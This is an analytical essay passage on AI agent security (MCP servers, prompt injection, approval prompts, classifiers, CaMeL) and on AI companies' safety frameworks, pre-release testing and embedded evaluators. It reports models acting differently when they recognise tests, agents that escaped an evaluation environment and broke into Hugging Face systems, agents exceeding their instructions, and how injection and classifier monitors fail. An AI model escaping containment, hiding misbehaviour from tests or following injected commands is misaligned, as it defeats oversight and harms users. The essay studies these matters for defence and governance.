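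MCP spread quickly in the meantime. Its software kits had 97 million downloads a month in December 2025, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and close to half a billion a month by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same package every time they build a program, but ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP.

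In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls budgets and membership, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. In November 2026, the maintainers announced that they would release a new version every six months, starting on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

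### Servers open to anyone

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working remote MCP servers on the public internet. About 41 per cent let anyone use their tools without credentials, 29 per cent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30 per cent used OAuth. The team tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each.

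Many open servers do little harm. Most of the servers in a random sample checked by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company that had meant to keep the server internal. The security company Wiz reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 42 per cent of the exposed servers in its data returned real data to an anonymous caller, though some of those servers are open on purpose.

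*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. This figure counts every server without OAuth, even one protected by a key. By the same measure, the figure in Zhou's larger sample would be about 70 per cent.

The surveys also disagree about how many servers have moved to newer versions of MCP. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the 2024 version, while Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 89 per cent on the version from March 2025. A server normally agrees to whatever version the caller proposes, if it supports that version, so the results may reflect the version each company's scanner proposed first. If so, neither figure shows how quickly owners update their servers.

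Requiring a login would keep strangers from using a server directly, but it wouldn't stop prompt injection. An agent can log in to the right email server, fetch the right message and still follow a command that somebody wrote in it.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands that appear in outside text, and the results have improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and none of the 720 succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent succeeded when the model had full access and about 6 per cent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions.

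Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The testers tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack against the current one. Even if no attack succeeds in 720 independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario always have the same result, the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

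Even a very low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. At 0.09 per cent, a malicious web page that 100,000 agents read would mislead about 90 of them.

David C is wary of filters that check incoming text for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He finds it more promising to mark outside text clearly as data, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

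### Asking the user to approve each action

Many agents ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. A user who reads the request carefully may notice that the action has nothing to do with the task. But research had already shown that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after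 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer, but independent evidence suggests the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

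Asking users for fewer, more meaningful approvals may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its security.

Anthropic replaces most of these requests with a second model, called a classifier, which checks each risky action. In the same experiment it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so interrupting a person for approval as well would have raised the total to 943, about half a percentage point more.

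Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to block the agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injected command can't reach it directly. It starts with a quick check that leans towards blocking, which wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. If that check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case again. This second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the full system missed 17 per cent, or about nine. Anthropic concedes that a person who reviews every action carefully might do better.

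In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, one week after announcing the change. In October, it said most of its other Claude apps would follow.

### Keeping the plan away from the data

A classifier can still make mistakes. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead uses ordinary software to enforce what an agent may do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which we can follow through a simple request such as "Send the meeting notes to whoever chaired the meeting."

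1. A *privileged* model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, finds the chair's address and sends the notes there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A *quarantined* model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source, and labels the notes with the people who may read them.
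5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. The policy might allow the notes to go only to people who attended the meeting.

An attacker who has tampered with the notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them. The attacker can still plant a false address. Willison's two models alone would have sent the notes to that address, but CaMeL can use its labels and policy to stop this.

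CaMeL's extra security reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test built on simulated office, banking and travel work. CaMeL's designers later raised their figure to 77 per cent, against 84 per cent for an agent without the protection. By those later figures, an agent completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it.

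CaMeL also needs more calls to a model, and somebody has to write a policy for every tool. If the policies are too strict, the system must ask the user for exceptions, and Tallam and Miller warn that people will then go back to approving requests without reading them.

Some tasks don't fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the general case, in which the untrusted data specifies the steps. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a colleague's emailed to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. Untrusted data can also influence a fixed program. If the program pays an invoice when it is overdue and files it otherwise, a false date can make it take the wrong action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents and finds that this manipulation, which it calls branch steering, remains possible.

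A simpler rule needs no second model. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to those that person would have. An agent that reads email from strangers could then summarise it but not make payments. However, this rules out many of the jobs people want agents for, such as paying the bills that arrive by email.

### Will these designs freeze?

MCP has some of the features that kept SS7 and BGP in place. Its first users had little reason to distrust the other end of the connection, and it spread before its security rules were ready. An application that dropped MCP would lose access to thousands of servers. When an attack succeeds, the user usually loses the money or the data, although an AI company with a bad reputation may lose customers.

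Approval requests could also protect the AI company. After a loss, it can point to a record showing that the user agreed to the action. British banks similarly treated a correct PIN as evidence against the customer. It is uncertain how much such a record would help an AI company in court. Anthropic's decision to make far fewer requests suggests that it doesn't value this protection very highly.

MCP itself seems less likely to become too entrenched to change, because a few maintainers control the protocol and have been willing to break compatibility. The July 2026 version removed the exchange of messages that used to open every connection, and marked several old features for removal after at least twelve months' notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Telephone operators have never had a comparable way to retire SS7.

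Server owners still have to update their servers, but AI-assisted rewriting has made this easier. GitHub (2026) notes that MCP now has official tests, which a coding agent can use to check an updated server. Many servers also don't last long enough to become old equipment. Padilla found that 41.6 per cent of the servers in one of his scans were gone three days later. Some may have been only temporarily offline, and the servers that large companies depend on are probably much more stable.

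No new version of MCP can remove prompt injection, because the weakness is in the models. The problem is more like the password in 2012 than like SS7, because specialists have accepted the flaw but the best-known alternative can't do everything people want. The lag so far is four years if counted from the public warnings of 2022. Counted from CaMeL, it is less than two years, and that count applies only to the tasks CaMeL can handle.

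A company could adopt CaMeL for those tasks on its own, because the design works with existing models and doesn't need other companies to change theirs. Network effects are therefore weak, and competition is a bigger obstacle. Customers notice at once when an agent refuses one task in twelve, but they can't see the attacks that the refusals prevent. Going without CaMeL may be a reasonable risk for an agent that summarises news, but it is much harder to justify for one that reads a stranger's email and can also move money.

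## AI companies' safety frameworks and pre-release tests

AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk to accept from their models. Since 2023 the leading companies have published the policies they follow, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*, for the gravest risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards.

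Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, pays outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and guards against theft of the model. It introduced these protections in May 2025.

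OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with *High* capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open up new routes, its capability is *Critical* and it needs safeguards during development too. Internal safety leaders review the safeguards, and the company's top managers make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

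### From a company's promise to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve published frameworks in its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

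Safety frameworks became a requirement in two steps. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Signatories must write a safety framework and report to regulators on their most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the AI Act's requirements either way, and the code helps them do so. California then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers above its computing-power threshold to publish a framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

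SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company that makes demanding promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises, which gives every company a reason to promise less.

Some companies now keep a document for regulators that is separate from their voluntary safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Keeping the two documents separate may make it easier for a company to weaken a voluntary promise without changing anything it has told regulators.

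### What a pre-release test can miss

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one random test and one random real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

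Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted, or may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Later in 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, addressed this in a study with OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that it misbehaved less when it believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

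Tests can greatly understate how often a model breaks the rules if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 2 per cent.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that a model's risks were low. Passing them didn't show that the risks were high either, because knowing the biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic used the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

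A third problem is that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, because the company is already using it internally. An incident in July 2026 supported this argument, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

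OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that seemed riskiest, and had missed some runs in which models could use tools. After the incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In its new monitoring system, detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators. If the alarm is serious and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. By November the system covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*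 (2026).

### Checking their own homework

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and recommends that independent auditors examine whole organisations, including their internal use of AI.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week for three months on a structured argument published by Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do such harm.

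The reviewers objected that people have done severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error in new software. The Knight Capital example is weaker because it falls below the reviewers' own bar for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was writing about a model that acts on purpose. But they show that one change made with privileged access can be enough to cause severe harm.

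The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research. They could review it only because the company had published it in unusual detail.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two companies began giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had access close to that of an employee. Its six members have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

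Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an early test of such openness. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, not just the much narrower categories it had described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since such details could speed up the technology METR worries about, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

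OpenAI's programme started in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes it as a pilot. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce has six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

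OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilot.

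Embedded assessors could correct several of the weaknesses above, because they can watch a model in ordinary internal use as well as in tests. Some conflict of interest remains, because the companies still choose their assessors, much as software suppliers choose their auditors, and could decline to invite them back. But the industry responded to METR's warning about internal use quickly by the standards of the historical cases, with METR's team arriving at Anthropic 21 months later.

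### What the companies have changed

The companies have always described their frameworks as unfinished, and they revise them often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. These are the main revisions by the three companies:

| Revision | Weakened or dropped | Strengthened or added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longer gaps between full tests; an ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
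| Anthropic, March 2025 | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed; requirements may change if a rival releases a risky model | Separate reports on safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model | Nothing major |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Nothing announced | Fuller risk assessment; more attention to internal use |
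| Anthropic, February 2026 | The pledge to pause; some safeguards became recommendations to the industry | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Nothing announced | Earlier tracking of some risks; stronger security, including against insiders |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Fewer staff see the full risk reports | An independent trust can demand outside review; Anthropic must disclose redactions |

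The most disputed change is the one Anthropic made in February 2026. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. It also promises a delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

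Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its promise. Anthropic had also made a similar promise by signing the Seoul commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, however, that the company did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic explains the change by saying that one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models, and that it could have kept its old promise on paper by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily.

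OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The contrast with the old rule exaggerates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new policy also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

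Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added duties. Its second version, in February 2025, introduced measures against models that deceive their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The third gave more detail on how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that in April 2026 the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Anthropic had relaxed its standard on insiders a year earlier, arguing that only a few employees could steal a model and that, for biological weapons, the larger danger was many users getting past the safeguards.

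### Is the convention freezing?

The requirement to have a framework is becoming hard to remove. California and the EU have written it into their rules, New York's law will follow in January, and repealing it would require new legislation. Companies have hired staff to write frameworks and risk reports, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have built much of their work around testing models and checking companies' claims. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its own procedures. Under its policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass every year with procedures that do little good. Card companies' security assessments have the same weakness.

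The contents of a framework, by contrast, are very easy to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company has a veto, and Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years. An AI company that keeps strict rules when its rivals don't may fall behind them, so it has a reason to drop those rules, whereas a telephone operator has no such reason to drop SS7.

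The legal duty could therefore become permanent while the promises behind it get weaker, leaving a formality like New York's hiring audits.

Codifying a company's promise can also protect it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, the company said it would handle the risk through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The EU's Code of Practice, however, names harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. A rule that names the risks is harder to reduce to a formality than one that requires only a document, but it will also be harder to correct if the list is wrong.

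### Learning or drifting

Whether frequent revision is good depends on whether the companies are learning from experience or getting used to danger. Karnofsky (2024) argues that they are learning, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

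He points out that other industries took decades to develop mature ways of managing risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, but nobody has comparable data on dangerous AI systems, and by the time such data exist the systems may already be doing harm. So he wants companies to release imperfect safety practices early and improve them, as they do with products. In his view, the realistic alternative to a vague commitment in 2024 was no commitment. He thinks critics should focus less on how rigorous a framework is and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions it left open. He is more cautious about legislation, because governments find it much harder to revise a bad rule.

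Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues fear in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that such revisions could hide a gradual decline. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The damage seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle came back safely, without anyone knowingly deciding to gamble with the crew's lives. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

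The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a shuttle with a 12 per cent chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights about one time in 20. A run of harmless AI releases is even weaker evidence that the next one will be harmless, since each new model is more capable than those before it.

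Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, organisations in which warnings don't reach the people who decide, and overseers who grow too close to the companies they oversee. They find all four in AI development. They admit they have no proof, because the same evidence fits companies learning under difficult conditions, and that AI companies think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters.

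Whether iteration leads to learning or drift depends on the feedback a company receives, so the two theories are more compatible than they seem. A software company improves its products quickly because users complain within days. An AI company also notices at once when a safeguard delays a release or annoys customers, but it may never find out that one prevented a disaster. If it revises its framework in response to this feedback, it will tend to relax the rules, even if everyone means well. Karnofsky's approach therefore needs a source of bad news other than disasters, such as outside assessors and public reports of incidents.

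### Evidence that would separate them

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of framework revisions with those of other events. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and should relax the frameworks after moves by competitors if companies are drifting.

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's change in February 2026 and OpenAI's exception in April 2025 both refer openly to rivals. OpenAI's new monitoring followed a security failure, and Google DeepMind tightened its rules in April 2026 without a public disaster to prompt it. A larger sample would help, but timing is weak evidence when companies release models so often. If rivals release a major model every three weeks on average, at random times, about 76 per cent of revisions will come within 30 days after a release by chance. Researchers would have to show that relaxed rules follow competitors'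 releases more often than tightened rules do. They should also judge the direction of each change without relying on the company's explanation, because a company that has drifted will sincerely describe the change as learning.

A better test is what a company does when a model comes close to a threshold. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and accepted delays and extra costs. Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In May 2025 it switched on its stronger safeguards but also narrowed the security standard they had to meet. It then revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the latest wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and has been difficult to define. This could well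 be true, but the definition matters because Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once a model crosses that threshold.

Before testing a model, companies could write down which results would count as crossing a threshold and give the document to an assessor who can publish it later. This would make the evidence much clearer, because readers could see whether a company had changed its mind about the model or about the threshold.

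How long the safeguards introduced after an incident last will also matter. OpenAI's new monitoring is expensive, and the memory of the Hugging Face break-in will fade. Cutting the monitoring would reflect learning if tests showed that a cheaper method caught the same behaviour, but cutting it because a year had passed without another break-in would repeat NASA's mistake.
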